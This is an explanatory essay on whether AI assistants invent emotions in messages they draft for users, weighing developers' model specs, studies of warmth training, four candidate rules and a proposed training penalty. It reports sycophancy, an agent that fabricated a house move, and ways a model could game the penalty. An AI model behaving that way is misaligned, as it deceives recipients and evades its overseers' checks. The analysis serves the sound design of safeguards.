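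Developers have also asked for warmth. In early 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described its models' default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". That style was meant for talking to the user, but the same model also writes the user's messages, and the warmth may well carry over into them.

That last step is an inference. The evidence on flattery concerns what models tell their users, not what they write for them, and the evidence on polishing is mixed. For example, Llama-3.1-8B was also trained on human preferences, but it usually deletes exclamation marks. A direct test would give the same terse drafts to one model before and after its preference training, and count the emotional signals each version added. It would also vary the product's instructions, because an instruction like "be friendly" could produce the same result without training on ratings.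 A developer could remove that instruction in a minute, but changing what the model learned from ratings would mean retraining it.

### What training for warmth can change

For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher further trained five language models, including GPT-4o, on answers rewritten in a warmer style. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They repeated conspiracy theories, got facts wrong and gave bad medical advice. They were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief, and the problem was worst when the user sounded sad. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer relying on those would have missed these problems. Training models to sound cold didn't have the same effect, which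 suggests that the warmth was responsible rather than the extra training.

The study has limited bearing on the Thursday message, because its models were answering their own users and their errors were about the world, not about anyone's feelings. It doesn't show that a warm model invents more regret on a user's behalf. But it does show that a developer who tries to change only a model's manner can also change how often its answers are true, which complicates any rulebook that treats tone and truthfulness as separate settings.

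### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, does roughly that. Each rule in it has a level of authority. A user can override the lowest level, called guidelines, without saying so. For example, asking for a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. Overriding the next level up requires an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) puts tone and style at the lowest level and truthfulness at the next, because a factual stance "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

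Added emotion can be a matter of tone or a factual claim. The exclamation mark in the Thursday message is tone, so a model could reasonably add it because the user seems friendly. "I was really looking forward to Thursday" is a claim, so if the rule on truthfulness covers claims made in a user's name, the model shouldn't add it unless the user explicitly asks.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values but kept its levels of authority. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the change was made because models are taking more consequential actions and need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

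#### Predicted decisions and predicted feelings

Faithfulness to intent can support adding some emotion. Under the new Spec, models should work out what people are trying to achieve, not just follow their words literally. A user who wants to move a lunch presumably also wants to stay on good terms with the other person, so adding "sorry" may serve the user's intent better than relaying four words alone.

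The Spec also limits this kind of guessing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made". On this reading, the assistant can't quietly take the anger out of the email because it expects the user to regret it.

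A decision doesn't exist until somebody makes it, but a user may already be sorry about Thursday without mentioning it. A prediction that the user is sorry can therefore be true today in a way that a prediction about a future choice can't. A defender of added emotion could argue that the passage doesn't apply to feelings, since the model is only describing what is already there.

But sending "I'm so sorry" involves a decision to tell this person as well as a feeling, and the passage does apply to that decision. If a model expressed its user's feelings without being asked, it would be treating a predicted choice as an actual one, even if it had identified the feelings perfectly.

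The Spec's new section on context points the same way. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, models should:

- keep what a user said separate from what they inferred;
- not turn a one-off request into a standing preference, so a user who once wanted a grovelling apology hasn't ordered one for every cancellation;
- state their assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or costly to get wrong.

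*OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example from the Spec in which a user who has told ChatGPT about her pregnancy in another conversation asks it to write to her colleagues about changing a restaurant. The pregnancy is real, but the message must not reveal it. The same principle would stop an assistant from declaring its user's secret love at the end of a note about the budget.

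Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples teach little about hard cases because their answers are obvious for several reasons. The pregnancy example fits that description. Nobody thinks the assistant should announce the pregnancy, and the example gives little help in deciding whether to add "so sorry", which is harmless, probably welcome and possibly untrue.

#### Tone of voice

The Spec used to give more guidance on manner. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a comparison by a Japanese news site, notes that the August 2026 version still had headings telling models to be warm, to love humanity, and to be concise and conversational when speaking aloud. OpenAI has since removed those headings. It now says that it deliberately leaves style, personality and many details of interaction open, and that users' preferences will determine them.

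Models therefore still seem free to vary vocal tone, as they were in 2025, because the new structure leaves tone open, though no heading grants that freedom. Leaving tone open works well enough when a user has said "keep it flat". It doesn't help much when the user of a synthetic voice has never mentioned tone, because the voice must have one anyway.

Mowshowitz objects to the deletions for a different reason, arguing that loving humanity was never a matter of style. But dropping "be warm" may improve messages sent in other people's names, because it removes one instruction that a model could mistake for permission to make its users sound warm too.

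#### What the values leave open about recipients

In Newsroom America's summary, honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An assistant could meet that standard by telling its user "I added an apology" and still leave the recipient deceived. Whether honesty also covers a false sentence sent under the user's name depends on whose statement it is. If it is the user's, as it would be with a human ghostwriter, the model hasn't lied to anyone.

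Other parts of the Spec do concern third parties. Models should extend care to people who appear in a piece of work or rely on it, and should follow the social and professional norms of the setting. According to 日本時事新聞, models need explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm others beyond what social norms accept. The Spec also includes a commitment, which Mowshowitz reports is unchanged, not to let the models be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation. That might cover a company that tested thousands of sad messages on sellers to see which earned the most.

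None of this settles the ordinary case. Social norms tolerate people who write "I was looking forward to it" without meaning it, so a model that follows those norms could write it too. Users can also change the rule on side effects, so permission would presumably come from them. A user who dreaded Thursday could give that permission in a sentence, and the recipient still wouldn't know that the user hadn't looked forward to it.

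### Other developers' rules

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models is stricter about white lies. It instructs Claude not to tell even those that smooth social life, such as claiming to love a gift one dislikes. It also instructs Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party when negotiating for someone, so it addresses the treatment of recipients more clearly than OpenAI's five values do.

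However, those honesty rules apply to Claude's own sincere assertions. Under them, Claude isn't lying when it writes a persuasive essay or plays a role at a user's request, and a message drafted in a user's name looks more like those cases. This exemption fits best when the user asked for the sentiment, so it fits the Thursday message badly, since nobody asked Claude to play a disappointed friend. In Project Deal, an agent made up a house move for its user, which shows that having such a rule doesn't guarantee that agents will follow it.

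For Google, Ahmed and colleagues used the 23 rules written for Sparrow, an early research chatbot. Those rules bar the chatbot from claiming feelings or a human life history of its own, but an assistant could follow them while attributing many feelings to its user.

### Four possible rules

A developer could address added emotion directly with one of several rules. The table applies four of them to the message "Can't make Thursday. Friday?"

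| Rule | What the assistant does | If the user is indifferent | If the user had been counting the days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the tone | Writes "I can't make Thursday. Would Friday work?" | Accurate | Accurate, but leaves out something they may have wanted to say |
| Allow courtesy, but no claims of feeling | Writes "Sorry, I can't make Thursday. Would Friday work?" | Accurate if the recipient takes "sorry" as a formula | Polite, with the same omission |
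| Ask before adding | Asks "Do you want to say anything about missing Thursday?" | Accurate, at the cost of a question | Accurate, if they answer |
| Add freely and show the changes | Writes "I'm so sorry, I was really looking forward to Thursday!" and highlights it | False, unless the user deletes it | Accurate by luck |

**Preserving the tone** is the easiest rule to explain, but it works better when the user has written a message for the recipient than when they have given the assistant an instruction. People are often curt with software, and "tell Sam thursday's off" is curt because Sam isn't meant to read it. An assistant that preserved that tone would sound rude to Sam when the user never intended it.

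The courtesy rule is close to what a good secretary does, but it is difficult to apply because the developer has to say where courtesy ends. One workable test is whether the recipient could sensibly ask "Were you really?" A recipient could ask that about "I was really looking forward to Thursday", but nobody asks it about "kind regards", and few people would ask it about a bare "sorry" in a message about scheduling. The developer would have to adjust the line for the language and the setting.

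Asking the user avoids guesswork, but people will switch off an assistant that asks about every cancelled lunch. The October Spec has a useful model. In an example Cornelißen describes, an agent pays its user's bills automatically but checks first if the payee's bank details have changed. An assistant could likewise send routine cancellations without checking and ask about feelings only when they matter, as in a condolence note or an apology for something serious. The wording of the question also matters, because "Shall I say how sorry you are?" is hard to refuse, and a user who taps "yes" may be approving polite wording more than reporting a feeling.

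Adding freely and showing the changes gives users the most finished draft but, like any marked-up draft, protects only those who check it.

The rules can be combined. OpenAI's new Spec seems closest to a mixture of the second and third, in which the AI follows ordinary norms in routine messages and asks about anything sensitive. An unsupervised agent could use the courtesy rule when there is nobody to ask.

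All four rules let the assistant add emotion when the user asks for it, for example by typing "say I was really looking forward to it". They protect users from additions they didn't request and recipients from being misled by accident, but they don't protect recipients from users who exaggerate on purpose. To prevent that, an assistant would have to question or refuse people who wanted to sound sorrier than they were. That might be reasonable when money or somebody's safety is at stake. In everyday correspondence it would be too intrusive, and the assistant would often be wrong about who was sincere.

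### A penalty for changing the feeling

Rules like these need some way into training. One possibility is to penalise a model for changing how the sender comes across, using the comparison that Chen and Chen built MEZZO to make. A reader, in practice another model, estimates an emotion in the message before and after editing, on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is the size of the change beyond some tolerance:

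penalty = |estimate after − estimate before| − tolerance

If the result is negative, the penalty is zero. It is also zero if the user asked for the change.

The penalty and figures in this example are invented. Suppose the reader puts regret at 0.2 in "Can't make Thursday. Friday?" and at 0.8 in the gushing version, and the tolerance is 0.1. The change of 0.6 exceeds the tolerance by 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5. Adding a courtesy such as "kind regards" might move the estimate from 0.2 to 0.25, which is within the tolerance, so there is no penalty.

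The penalty also has to compete with whatever makes raters like warm drafts. Suppose raters score the gushing draft 0.9 and a plain one 0.7, and training subtracts the penalty multiplied by some weight, *w*. The gushing draft still wins as long as

0.9 − 0.5*w* > 0.7

which is true for any *w* below 0.4. A developer who set the weight at 0.2 would have a penalty on paper and an assistant that gushed as before.

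Because the formula ignores the direction of the change, it also covers removed emotion. Chen and Chen give the example of two online comments, one mildly dismissive and one openly hostile. Their reader scored the originals at 0.33 and 0.93 for toxicity, and the polished versions at 0.04 and 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.1, the penalties would be 0.19 and 0.82. Somebody trying to protect recipients would want the larger penalty to fall, as it does here, on making the hostile writer sound harmless. The waiver would apply if the user had asked to sound calmer.

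#### Where the penalty goes wrong

The reader can be wrong. It scored the milder of those two comments, unedited, at 0.33, while human annotators had rated it 0.17. That error of 0.16 is larger than the whole tolerance, and it cancels out only if it affects both versions equally. Some of the loss that Chen and Chen measured arose because the reader was unfamiliar with polished prose, since retraining it recovered part of the loss. A penalty based on the original reader would therefore punish some edits that hadn't changed the feeling. A penalty based on a reader trained on American English might also discourage good translation, because that reader might score a routine Japanese apology as deep remorse.

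Even a perfect reader would judge the draft, not what the user felt. If a heartbroken user typed four flat words, the penalty would favor an assistant that kept them flat. That is a defensible choice, but the penalty then enforces the rule about preserving tone and doesn't distinguish added emotion the user felt from added emotion the user didn't.

Models in training also tend to find whatever a score fails to measure. Several gaps are easy to predict:

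- **Free nudges.** An assistant could add 0.1 of regret to every message without paying anything. If training compared each edit only with the previous version, six such edits would take the Thursday message from 0.2 to 0.8 for free. The comparison has to go back to what the user first typed.
- **Swapped feelings.** Turning "furious" into "heartbroken" may leave overall intensity unchanged, so the reader needs a separate score for each emotion.
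- **Invented facts.** "I'd moved two meetings to keep Thursday free" contains no emotional word, and a reader might score it low. It would still persuade the recipient that the user cared.
- **Easy permission.** If a request waives the penalty, a model can learn to obtain requests, for example by offering to "make this friendlier" every time. The waiver is also too generous as it stands, because "a bit warmer" would excuse any amount of warmth.

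The easiest way for an assistant to avoid the penalty entirely is to return every draft unchanged. Qwen3-14B came close to doing this when Chen and Chen asked it to keep the writer's tone. The penalty therefore only makes sense alongside a reward for editing well. It also requires an original draft to compare with. When a user says "write to Sam and cancel", there is no such draft, and an estimate of the emotion in the instruction would measure how the user talks to software rather than to Sam. This is a serious gap because tools that draft from short instructions have the most room to add emotion.

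### Whether the training would carry over

A model that had learned not to add feelings to lunch cancellations might still add heartbreak to a condolence note. OpenAI's March article lists reasons why its models fall short of the Spec, and one is that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. For example, an assistant might learn to avoid the phrase "so sorry" rather than learn not to invent regret, and then write "gutted" instead.

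Models don't always follow their developers' published rules. Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 such rules. GPT-4.1, one of the models tested, wrote the test prompts, and the judges were also among the 16, so some models graded their own answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 74% or 79% of the time (the paper gives both figures), and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's 64% of the time. In one failure, GPT-4.1 broke a rule about being rationally optimistic by making unrealistic guarantees. These models are old now, and the prompts were designed to be difficult, so current assistants may do much better. But *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October Spec.

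The most encouraging evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026), which reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite a different task. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

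If that result applied here, a developer would do better to teach a model why it matters whose feelings a message expresses than to show it thousands of corrected cancellation messages. The training material might include conversations in which the model helps someone decide whether to send an apology they don't mean, or explains to a recipient what an assistant can and can't know about its user.

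However, Jack Lindsey writes in Anthropic's December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two documents are compatible, because one reports methods that worked in particular experiments and the other describes what usually happens. Together, they make it unsafe to assume that a principle taught in text will hold in speech.

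Added warmth may also be harder to train away than the misbehaviour in those experiments. Blackmail or sabotage looks wrong, at least on reflection, whereas telling a friend that someone was looking forward to seeing them looks kind. A model trained to care about people could easily treat it as good conduct. The model needs a narrower and less intuitive rule, which is to be kind without attributing warm feelings to someone who hasn't expressed them.

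Developers could test fairly easily whether a model had learned not to add emotions its user never expressed. They could train it on cancellations in English, then test it on condolence notes, haggling, translated apologies and phone calls. The test should include users who ask for a warm message, because a model that had simply learned to avoid emotion would pass everything else.
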